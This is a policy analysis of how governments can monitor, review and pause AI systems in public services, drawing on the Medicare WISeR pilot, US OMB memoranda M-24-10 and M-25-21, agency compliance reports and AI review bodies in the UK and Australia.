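# How governments can review and pause AI systems as fast as the systems change

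## Why government programmes learn more slowly than AI systems change

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help assess benefit claims, sort cases by urgency, make forecasts and write to citizens. A department usually buys the AI from a supplier and runs it as part of a programme, which goes through funding, approval, delivery and evaluation in a fixed order. This programme cycle usually takes several years. Within weeks, however, the supplier may replace the model, or applicants may start to send in different kinds of claim. A system that worked well when officials approved it may then make mistakes for months before anyone is due to review it again.

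Proposals for closing this gap include permanent review bodies, shorter programmes, emergency orders, written rules on who must be told of a problem and how soon, and officials with the power to pause a system, which means halting all or part of its use for a time and setting conditions for restarting. How much any of them would help depends on how long the cycles are, how fast the AI changes, and how many people get a wrong decision in between.

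### How long a programme cycle lasts

In the United Kingdom, the slowest cycle is the spending review, in which the finance ministry sets how much each department may spend for several years ahead. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (June 2025) fixed day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29 and capital budgets, which pay for lasting assets, up to 2029-30. According to *Chart of the week*, published by the accountants' institute ICAEW, this covers three financial years of day-to-day spending from 1 April 2026 and four of capital spending. Decisions ministers made in June 2025 therefore still govern day-to-day spending in March 2029, three years and nine months later.

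Departments will get another chance to ask for money at the next spending review, which is due in 2027, according to Politics Home's *Treasury Minister Warns Some Departments Face Real-Terms Cuts At Spending Review* (2026). The UK government's *Performance review of digital spend* recommends that a group of ministers agree digital priorities at least six months before that process begins. If a service starts to go wrong after that date, its department has probably missed the easiest time to ask for money.

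The United States Congress formally has a shorter budget cycle. It votes on much of the federal budget one year at a time, with each budget year starting in October, and passes a stopgap law when it misses that date. Agreements with the companies that do the work can last much longer.

WISeR, a pilot in Medicare (the US public health insurance scheme for older people), combines a government programme that learns slowly with AI systems that change faster. Since January 2026, doctors in six states who provide certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain or electrical nerve stimulators, must either ask for approval in advance or face a review before Medicare pays. Private companies carry out the reviews with the help of AI, and a human clinician must check every refusal. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, pays the companies a share of the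 spending that their refusals avert. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) gives the pilot six years, until 31 December 2031, in two three-year agreement periods.

The WISeR application form asked each applicant to describe the AI algorithms it planned to use. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, applications closed on 25 July 2025, CMS named the companies on 6 November, and the pilot began on 1 January 2026. By then the descriptions were more than five months old, and the first agreements had three years to run.

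CMS can act between scheduled reviews. It may audit each company every year, run smaller audits whenever it sees a need, and drop a company at any time for poor performance. Companies must report a data or security incident within an hour. But the full audit and the quality-based pay adjustment, which are the scheduled checks on the quality of companies' decisions, happen once a year.

In practice the agency checked sooner. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters from the first three months of 2026 in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. On 6 February it told Genzeon, the company for New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. An agency can therefore find problems in a six-year programme within its first year. But most of the problems CMS found were easy to count: late letters,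 missing letters and an online portal that had not opened. CMS questioned a pattern of denials only in its letter to Virtix Health, in Washington state.

Members of Congress who wanted to end the pilot had a slower route. In June 2026 a House committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for it. Olsen (2026), in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, read the vote as a further sign of lawmakers' concern about delays to care. In July the Senate defeated a repeal attempt along party lines, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). The House bill then stalled, and Congress instead passed a stopgap law that left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, which reopens the question six months after the committee's vote. An annual budget gives a legislature one good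 opportunity a year to stop something, and Hanson's account shows how easily that opportunity can be missed.

### Why the cycles are slow

Legislatures keep control of public money by voting it for fixed periods and fixed purposes. A department that discovers in its second year that it needs a monitoring team must therefore pay for the team from a budget it had already settled.

Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, argue that governments are slowed by fixed budgets, procurement cycles and the duty to make decisions that officials can justify in public. They call the result "speed asymmetry". An employee can start using a new AI tool in minutes, while a rule to govern the tool takes months or years to write and bring in. Their opening example is a 2023 notice in which the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants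 not to put sensitive data into generative AI tools, which staff across Whitehall had already been using for months. The paper is conceptual and about cyber security, so it is better evidence for why the gap exists than for how large it is.

Besides being slow, standard procurement focuses on cost, vendor stability and performance under the contract. Officials do not usually ask, as Salahuddin and colleagues point out, what data the model learned from or how well it withstands attack. If nobody examined those properties at the start, officials have no baseline to compare with when the model changes.

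In the UK, government funding also tends to be poorly suited to checking AI systems as they change. Retesting a model after an update, sampling its decisions and paying someone to respond to alarms are all running costs, but the UK government's *State of digital government review* found that many departments can get capital more easily than operating money, and that budgets favour new programmes over the continuous improvement of existing ones. In the 2021 spending review, operating money made up less than half of central government's digital and data funding, against 78% in a comparison group. Trendall (2025), in *Plan to overhaul 'overly complex' digital funding models promises 'paradigm shift'*, reported that the government itself had concluded that its funding mechanisms delay decisions. Departments are now testing three mechanisms that are more flexible, according to the UK government's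 *Changing how we fund digital work*.

The duty to justify decisions is harder to argue with. Someone who loses a benefit or a treatment is owed a reason, and courts, auditors and elected members may ask for it too. Skipping a step saves time but can later undermine a programme's legitimacy. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the document that launched WISeR to Congress before it took effect. Haste also caused practical problems. In their replies to the letters that Hanson describes, Genzeon and Zyter, the company for Arizona, largely blamed a rushed start. CMS opened the service a little over five months after applications closed, which is quick for a government, and some of its contractors were not ready.

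### Three ways the AI can change

An AI system changes when its supplier releases a new model version, when the supplier alters the existing version, or when the model stays the same but its inputs, users or surroundings change, which engineers call drift. Officials need to tell these apart because each leaves different traces. A new version normally comes with an announcement and test results, while a change to an existing version may come with neither. Drift involves no action by the supplier, so there is nothing to announce.

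Three releases by Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, show how quickly new versions can follow one another. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, published its findings on Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, which sets out test results at release, is dated 1 September, 84 days later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed 69 days after that, on 9 November. (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.) METR (2026) was already observing version 5.2 on 23 September, three weeks after 5.1 came out and before the announcement of 5.2.

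At that pace, a supplier would go through about 13 to 16 versions during one three-year WISeR agreement. This estimate extrapolates from two intervals at one company. A department also need not take every version, and can often stay on an old one until the supplier withdraws it.

AI systems can improve a lot from one version to the next. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, has stronger security controls than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so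 members of the public would not get the same performance.

The security firm Irregular saw a big jump on other tests, though a less absolute one. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. The two sets of results are reasonably consistent, because a range that a model either completes or doesn't will show a broad improvement as a jump from never to always.

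Forecasts and tests go out of date at a similar rate. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April 2026 a model completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. The institute responded by building a series of harder simulated networks, and by 1 December two models had solved the hardest of them. METR had the same difficulty when it tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

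A model's skill at breaking into networks is a poor guide to how accurately it reads a benefits claim form. A newer version may well read the form more accurately, but a version that is better overall can still be worse at some things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September, reports that in long conversations the model handled questions about biological weapons better than its predecessor, Opus 5, but handled questions about surveillance and influence operations worse. A department that approved one version has learned something about the next, but not enough to skip testing it.

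An AI model can change while its name stays the same. When the AI Security Institute first tested Claude Mythos Preview on its 32-step network attack, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the model), also called Mythos Preview, finished in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system, which no model had done before. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck, so the second range is better evidence that the model had changed. An official who had recorded only the model's name would have had no record of the difference.

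A supplier can also change a system by adjusting the filters around the model, without changing the model itself. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with what it calls a "temporarily wider safety margin" against misuse while it worked on reducing the number of harmless requests that its filters block by mistake, so it expected the product's behaviour to change after release. For a public service, a filter that becomes looser or stricter overnight can matter as much as a new model.

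**Drift.** An AI system's accuracy can change even when nobody alters the system. This could happen in WISeR in two ways. First, the companies judge requests against Medicare's coverage rules, and CMS expects some of those rules to change during the pilot. A model that correctly applied last year's rule would start to give wrong answers when the new rule took effect. Second, CMS plans to exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the criteria. The remaining requests will then include a larger share of doubtful cases, so an accuracy figure measured on the earlier mix will no longer hold.

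### Feedback delay and what it costs

Feedback delay, the time from the start of a failure to the end of its effects, has four parts. Detection is the time until someone notices the failure. Escalation is the time the evidence takes to reach a person with the authority to act. Decision is the time that person takes to choose a response. Execution is the time it takes to carry out that response by switching the system off or returning to an earlier version, moving cases to another process, and putting right the decisions that went wrong.

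The WISeR letters give a rough measure of how long CMS took to respond to a fault. Genzeon's oldest unanswered cases had waited 23 days on 6 February, so the company received them around 14 January and should have answered by about the 17th. CMS sent its letter about 20 days later. That period covers detection, escalation and the decision to write, but not the later repair, for a fault that anyone with a list of open cases could see.

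Suppose a benefits service makes 2,000 AI-assisted decisions a week and gets 3% of them wrong, which is 60 a week. The supplier then updates the model, and the error rate rises to 8%, or 160 a week. Each week of delay in ending the failure causes 100 extra wrong decisions.

Suppose also that officials find such failures only at scheduled reviews. If the failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two reviews, the average wait for the next one is half the interval. The expected number of extra errors before detection is then

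extra errors = decisions per week × rise in error rate × (review interval in weeks ÷ 2)

which for an annual review gives 2,000 × 0.05 × 26 = 2,600. The last column of the table adds six weeks for escalation, decision and execution, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Reviews | Average wait | Extra errors before detection | Extra errors with six more weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 26 weeks | 2,600 | 3,200 |
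| Monthly | about 2 weeks | about 220 | about 820 |
| Weekly | half a week | 50 | 650 |

Going from annual to monthly reviews prevents nearly 2,400 wrong decisions per failure, while going from monthly to weekly prevents only about 170 more. The other parts of the delay add 100 wrong decisions a week, however often reviews take place. Once reviews are monthly, a department would therefore gain more by cutting two weeks from the time it takes to act than by reviewing every week. With annual reviews, detection makes up most of the delay, so a fast decision afterwards saves comparatively little.

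This calculation understates the harm from slow reviews. It assumes that a review always catches the failure, but a rise in errors from 3% to 8% may be hard to see in a small sample. It also uses the average wait for a review, whereas a failure that begins the day after an annual review runs for a full year and adds 5,200 errors. Finally, it counts only new errors, not how long their effects last. A family that the service wrongly refused in the second week goes without the money until someone reopens the case, even if the system itself stopped long ago.

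If a service adopts its supplier's new version every ten to twelve weeks, it will go through four or five versions between annual reviews. Even a careful review may therefore describe a model that the service no longer runs. Reviewers can still learn from it about staff, contracts and complaints, but they will learn little about the AI now in use.

People who agree on this still disagree about the remedy. Some think the officials who run a service should decide when to pause it, because they see failures first and know how a pause would affect the people who depend on the service. Others want a standing body outside the programme to order the pause, since officials who answer for a programme's success have reasons to keep it going. Still others would shorten the programmes, so that funding, contracts and approvals come up for renewal before the AI has changed much.

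## The view that the officials running a service should decide when to pause it

Supporters of local control want the manager of a service, or an official one or two levels up, to decide when to pause its AI. The people who run a benefits office, for example, are usually well placed to notice first when its AI system starts to go wrong, because they see appeals pile up or caseworkers overrule the system more often than they did last month. They also know things a distant reviewer would have to ask about, such as which claims are urgent and whether enough staff remember how to process one by hand.

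They also expect local officials to act sooner. In the benefits example above, a manager who ended the failure one week after noticing it, instead of six, would prevent 500 wrong decisions.

An official who answers for the whole service also has to weigh the wrong refusals a faulty system will make if it stays on against the thousands of claims that may be left in a queue if it is switched off. An outsider who takes the blame for wrong refusals but never for queues would probably pause too readily. But this argument works only if the official answers for both. A manager whose targets cover speed and savings but not wrong refusals has good reason to leave the system running.

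### How the US rules divide the decision

The United States government has largely built this view into the rules for its own use of AI. The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. Its director, Vought (2025), issued the current version, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21), on 3 April 2025. The memorandum directs agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" identify, assess, reduce and accept the risks of each use of AI. Footnotes encourage agencies to pick officials who are accountable for the result that the AI is there to help produce.

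The main safeguards apply only to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. An independent reviewer from the same agency, who had no part in developing the system, then looks for gaps in the assessment. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and sign the assessment. M-25-21 does not prevent that official from signing despite the reviewer's objections.

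Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for changes to the AI, its data and the setting where staff use it. As written, this requirement covers new versions, unannounced changes and drift.

Each agency also has a Chief AI Officer, who must both promote and oversee AI. The officer sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, and may at any time overrule a colleague's decision that a use is not. The officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system, after finding in writing that applying it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, may revoke it at any time, and cannot delegate the power to grant waivers to anyone more junior.

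Pilots are exempt from the safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. People must be able to opt out where possible. M-25-21 sets no maximum number of months or cases for a pilot.

Agencies must safely discontinue any high-impact use of AI that lacks the required safeguards. They must also have a plan to pause high-impact AI that performs poorly until they have fixed it, and they must abandon the system if they cannot reduce the risk enough.

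These duties fall on "the agency", however, and M-25-21 does not name the official who orders the pause. The rules are clearer about who may accept a risk than about who must act when the risk turns out to be worse than expected. A Chief AI Officer could force a pause indirectly by revoking a waiver or ruling that a use is high-impact, since the use might then lack a required safeguard. Neither route helps much when a system has complete paperwork but its error rate has just doubled.

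### A timetable in years

Apart from the monitoring, most of the schedule in M-25-21 is slow. Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year and a compliance plan every two years until 2036. A supplier that released models at Anthropic's recent pace would release nine or ten versions between compliance plans. Each large agency had 90 days to convene a governance board chaired by its deputy secretary, but the memorandum does not specify how often the board must meet.

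M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). The earlier memorandum, known as M-24-10, called for more frequent checks. M-24-10 used the terms "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" for roughly what is now high-impact AI. M-25-21 kept many of the safeguards but loosened several rules on timing and on who decides.

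| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Governance board meets | At least twice a year | No set frequency |
| Human review of AI in use | At least yearly and after significant changes, with new real-world tests | "Periodic", where feasible |
| Who can rule that a use on the presumed high-risk list is not high-risk | Only the Chief AI Officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
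| Pilots on real cases | No general exemption | Exempt if limited and certified |
| Time to comply or stop | About eight months, with extensions of up to a year | Twelve months |

Even under the 2024 rules, a service could have gone a year between reviews if nobody noticed a significant change. Both memoranda allow agencies to do more than the minimum. The *Department of Labor Compliance Plan* (Kuppa, 2025) describes an AI council that meets every quarter, monthly meetings between the Chief AI Officer and each part of the department, and a duty to report changes to an AI use as soon as staff know of them.

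### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. The deadline was a rare chance to see what officials do when the rules require them to stop their own systems. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had responded.

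The best evidence for local control comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department reported on all the required safeguards for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. If those four are not among the 90, it withdrew about 4% of its high-impact systems. A central committee would struggle to know 90 or more medical and administrative systems as well as the people who work with them.

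The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, but did not say how many there were. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records.

Other agencies reclassified some of their high-impact uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with both of its high-impact uses in operation, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a records management system. The EPA's one remaining high-impact use in operation still did not meet all the requirements after the deadline.

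A new label may well be correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails is hardly the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But relabelling a system doesn't change it and is much easier than pausing it, so these agencies' inventories can look compliant even if no system has become safer.

The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. Health and Human Services includes CMS, which runs the WISeR pilot. Agencies that claim full compliance may also be doing so too early. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was unfinished and no independent review had been completed.

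The only waiver FedScoop described was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy classed the tool as not high-impact, so it may not have needed a waiver. The power to revoke waivers has therefore had little practical use so far.

Homeland Security's update arrived in July. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the department had listed 51 high-impact uses in January. It had also listed 46 uses that the rules presumed to be high-impact but that its officials had decided were not. One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to check people's identity from their faces or fingerprints. Agents had been using it since May 2025, although Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished the impact assessment or set up a way to appeal.

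FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that by July the department had filled in most of the missing safeguards and retired four uses. One was ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely people were to disappear while their immigration cases were open. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended, so its retirement may have had little to do with the deadline.

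Other changes in the same inventory are harder to defend. ICE returned a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, to pilot status and deleted everything it had written about the tool's safeguards. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking tool without giving a reason, and also deleted its safeguard entries. The Transportation Security Administration did raise one tool, used for screening, to high-impact. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that the department and ICE had fallen short of even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

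The Small Business Administration reported in its public inventory that it had no high-impact AI uses. Its inspector general then found that the agency had never convened its AI board and had no process for identifying such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inventory also left out a pilot the agency was running to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and M-25-21 lists detecting fraud against government services among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

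Central guidance can also narrow what counts as high-impact AI. M-25-21 presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably is not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

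Local officials do sometimes stop their own systems, but they also have much influence over whether the duty to stop applies to them. When they relabel a system, they often explain the new label less fully than the old one. At the Small Business Administration, someone outside the programme had to challenge the label, which is one reason others want an independent body to hold the power to pause systems.

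### Whether anyone has the authority to stop a live system

Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, agrees that someone inside the agency should be able to stop a system. In an April 2026 Nextgov commentary, *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, he argues that agencies have not settled who that person is. A system may pass every legal and procurement check and then start to go wrong months later, when staff already rely on it. Sidney wants a designated person to be able to halt the system or narrow its use without first going through legal, technical and managerial reviews. He also wants records of who approved the system, the limits of that approval, and who chose to keep relying on the system. He wants contracts to give agencies the logs and change notices they need.

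Some agencies had already named who could stop their AI systems before he wrote. National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025) reports that the Chief AI Officer at Veterans Affairs and the chief information officer at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau may suspend or terminate AI that lacks the minimum safeguards. At Labor, the Chief AI Officer's office can issue a binding order to discontinue a use of AI.

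But when an audit finds that a use does not comply, Kuppa first gives the Chief AI Officer and the office concerned three months to fix it, and Labor's order follows only if they cannot. The plan does not require the office to stop using the system in the meantime. In the benefits example, another 13 weeks would mean 1,300 more wrong decisions.

The Department of Agriculture's arrangements come closer to what Sidney fears. The *USDA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Alvares, 2025) gives the Chief AI Officer ultimate authority, but if a use has to end, that officer is to work with the chief information security officer and, as needed, with the chief information officer and the deputy secretary. The plan sets no time limit. The department has written some of its rules for generative AI into its cloud systems so that software can enforce them automatically, but these rules can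 only catch problems that someone anticipated.

Sidney's charge is therefore too broad, though he is right about the harder case, an approved system that stops working well. The powers at Veterans Affairs, the consumer bureau and Labor all apply to AI that fails to comply with the rules. An official could argue that this covers a failing system too, because monitoring and reducing harm are required safeguards, and an agency that ignores a rising error rate is neglecting them. But the official would have to make that legal argument while the system was failing. It would be simpler for each agency to name one official and a deputy for every high-impact system, and to state that either may pause it on suspicion. This would fit within M-25-21 as it stands and would not require a new body.

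### Whether enough people are left to check

Naming an official to pause a service does little good if nobody has time to notice that the service is failing. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. He said government will have to let AI tools do the work and then report back (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

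Rojas would still give AI agents minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only where the agency had a strong risk management framework and continuously monitored its networks and tools. He was also speaking as a security manager, and a benefits decision needs judgement that network monitoring cannot provide.

Other officials at the conference put more weight on human checks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because whoever hands it over remains responsible for what happens. The National Nuclear Security Administration limits its staff to specific models whose output it believes it can trust, which leaves less to check. This makes sense for an agency that can turn down new versions, but it doesn't address drift.

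Knowing when to pause a service also takes far fewer people than checking every decision. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each case. Checking all 2,000 weekly decisions in the benefits example would take about 333 hours, or nine full-time staff. Checking a random sample of 100 would take about 17 hours, less than half of one person's week. A department that cannot afford nine reviewers may still be able to afford the sample, although it could no longer correct each mistake before it reaches a claimant.

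Rojas's own department shows how limited these checks can be. Alvares reports that it has limited resources for reviewing suppliers' terms, tests software too little, and has difficulty finding out which AI model a commercial product contains. While the department considered paying an outside company to test its AI, its Chief AI Officer relied on "evidence and testimonials" from the leaders of each AI product to judge whether the safeguards were in place. An officer in that position has the authority to stop a system but learns about it mainly from the people who want to keep it. The department got useful results cheaply from a team of volunteers who tried to get around the guardrails of AI products before release and found major problems that ordinary IT testing had missed.

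Staff cuts also make a pause harder. An office with too few people to check its AI probably has too few to process claims without it, so its manager may leave the system running even after seeing it go wrong.

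## The view that a standing body outside the programme should be able to pause it

A manager who keeps a faulty system running because the office could not cope without it may be sparing claimants a long queue, protecting the programme's figures, or both, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Departments judge programme staff largely on delivery. A pause makes the delivery figures worse within days, while wrong refusals may take months to show up as successful appeals.

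Supporters of outside control therefore want to give the power to pause a system to a standing review body that can examine it at any time. Members with no stake in the programme's targets could act on a rising error rate between scheduled reviews without worrying about how a pause would affect their own record. They might also notice faults that no single manager could. If a supplier's update makes a model slightly less accurate in five departments, each manager may put one bad week down to chance, but a body that receives figures from all five can see that accuracy fell everywhere at once.

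### Why buyers make poor regulators

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, has argued for such a body since 2023. That March, the UK government said it had no plans for a new AI regulator. Existing regulators would issue guidance, and public bodies would have to control the AI they bought largely through their contracts with suppliers.

In the University of Bristol policy briefing *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, Sanchez-Graells argues that this arrangement gives public buyers a structural conflict of interest, because their wish to use the AI can outweigh the protection of people's rights. They are also short of digital skills, and relying on consultants to fill the gap makes the risks worse. The briefing is about purchasing, but a department's interest in keeping its AI probably grows once staff depend on it.

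Orla Lynskey, a legal scholar who reviewed this work for the online journal Jotwell in 2024, describes the problem as a reversal of roles. A procurement team normally works for the department that will use the system, but regulation by contract requires the team to police that department. Lynskey adds that procurement law has most of its effect before a contract begins. It therefore does little when a supplier replaces the model a year later.

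In *External oversight and mandatory requirements for public sector digital technology adoption*, Sanchez-Graells (2023) proposes moving oversight from buyers to a new "AI in the Public Sector Authority", independent of both politicians and industry and with enough technical skill to check suppliers' claims. It would approve technical standards, or write them where industry had produced none good enough. It would also license public bodies' use of AI before deployment and make sure they kept to the rules afterwards. He prefers a new authority because he thinks giving existing regulators extra duties would leave oversight fragmented.

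No government has tried this design, and Sanchez-Graells acknowledges that it needs much more detailed work. The licence matters most for pauses, because an authority that could suspend a licence within hours could stop a failing system. But an authority that has licensed a system also has a reason not to pause it, because a pause would suggest that its own check had missed something. The officers who order pauses should therefore be separate from those who grant licences.

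The proposal is also politically difficult. Sanchez-Graells (2025) repeated the call for a dedicated authority in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, but conceded in a related post that calling for more caution on AI is not politically popular.

### What happens after approval

Another reason for a standing body is that existing checks tend to stop once a system is approved. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. The study focused on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, but the officials mostly described how their agencies control digital projects in general.

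In these agencies, separate units for matters such as data protection and cyber security can veto a project. Project teams consult them at specific points, such as when they start a project, use a new kind of data, move to the next stage of deployment, or add a feature. The agencies did not generally treat oversight as a continuing task after approval. These consultations would miss drift, because it happens without the project team doing anything that needs approval. They could also miss an unannounced change by the supplier. Only one of the six officials could name a body in their organisation that dealt specifically with AI and had formal authority.

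Officials often described the relationship between project teams and compliance units as adversarial. Some admitted to censoring themselves or cutting back a project before they showed it to the unit. Staff who hide things from a unit that can block a project may also hide them from an outside body that can pause a service. That body would need figures that came automatically from the service, as well as whatever managers chose to report.

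Six interviews cannot show how common these problems are. All the officials had taken a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, so they were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. Schmitz and colleagues also warn against applying the results directly to other countries.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework for ministries, courts and other public institutions to keep checking AI after approval. It has six layers: tracking what AI can do, sorting uses by risk, setting controls that take effect under agreed conditions, combining several safeguards, redesigning the work around the AI, and revising the rules on a fixed cycle.

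The conditional controls are the most relevant to pauses. Officials would agree in advance that certain capabilities, patterns of incidents or signs of misuse would automatically trigger stricter access, independent review, more human oversight or a suspension. People would then settle the argument before the failure. If a manager and a reviewer agree in January that eight errors in 100 cases means a pause, they don't have to argue about it in June, when the manager has a target to meet.

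Xavier suggests revising the arrangements every three or six months, with a compulsory review of incidents, near misses and model updates. In the benefits example, the average wait for a quarterly review would be six and a half weeks, allowing 650 extra wrong decisions before detection, or 1,300 if reviews were half-yearly. The automatic triggers would therefore have to catch most errors, but Xavier does not give values for them. He draws the framework from official reports and other research, and says he has not tested it.

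### What existing bodies can do

The UK, the Australian state of New South Wales and the Australian federal government have set up AI review bodies, but none of these bodies can order a pause. They give advice, and the department or agency concerned decides whether to pause.

| | UK Responsible AI Advisory Panel | New South Wales AI Review Committee | Australian federal AI Review Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
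| Members | 8–12 unpaid outside experts | 12, of whom 10 are from outside government | 6, all from government |
| Meetings | At least quarterly, plus smaller ad hoc meetings | No schedule in its public description | First meeting planned for late June 2026 |
| What it sees | Projects that come to it or that the minister sends | Systems that agencies rate as high or critical risk | High-risk, sensitive or novel uses before deployment, and serious incidents after the response |
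| Power | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |

The terms of reference in the UK Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025) allow the panel to examine in detail government AI projects classified no higher than "OFFICIAL - SENSITIVE". That probably covers most public services. But departments have no general duty to submit their projects, and the panel's initial term is only one year.

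The terms came out in July 2025 and the panel first met in March 2026. Jeni Tennison, who chairs the panel, wrote in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) that it met again in June. She described it as a pilot and "not a governance body", and said it could not give assurance that public bodies were using AI responsibly.

The panel also lacks the time. Its members each give one or two hours a month, 8 to 24 hours in total. Checking 100 decisions a week in the benefits example would take about 70 hours a month.

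The panel has already encountered one problem that a body with stronger powers would also face. Tennison reports that public bodies often lack sets of questions with good, correct answers, which makes language models' output hard to test. Without something like this, nobody can show that a system has become less accurate.

The New South Wales committee works more like a real approval step. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* explains that agencies must submit any system that the state's assessment framework rates as high or critical risk, although they keep full authority over what to do next. Brookes's *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* reported that the committee passed a dozen projects in its first year, all of which needed changes to pass. One was a facial matching system to speed up background checks on people who work with children. Non-binding advice can evidently have a lot of influence,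 at least before deployment, when an agency still wants the committee's approval.

The committee's reach has grown since then. In September 2025 agencies had to assess their bespoke AI projects only if these were worth more than A$5 million, according to InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office*. techpartner.news' *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* describes rules from August 2026 under which agencies must register every AI use and refer those rated high or critical. The benefits system would presumably have to be referred, since the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives a chatbot that helps people apply for services as an example of high risk.

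The agency's own assessment still determines whether the committee sees a system. An agency that underrates a system's risk can therefore avoid the committee, much as US agencies can avoid safeguards by reclassifying a use. The committee's pace of about a dozen projects a year is reasonable for approvals but far too slow for emergencies.

**Australia's federal government.** The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the government on digital projects, announced the federal committee on 22 June. The agency's chief executive chairs it, and its members include the Privacy Commissioner and the general manager of Australia's AI Safety Institute. iTnews reported in *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* that the government had intended to choose members from within the public service. Officials from other agencies have no direct stake in most of the programmes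 they review, but they are less independent than the outsiders in New South Wales.

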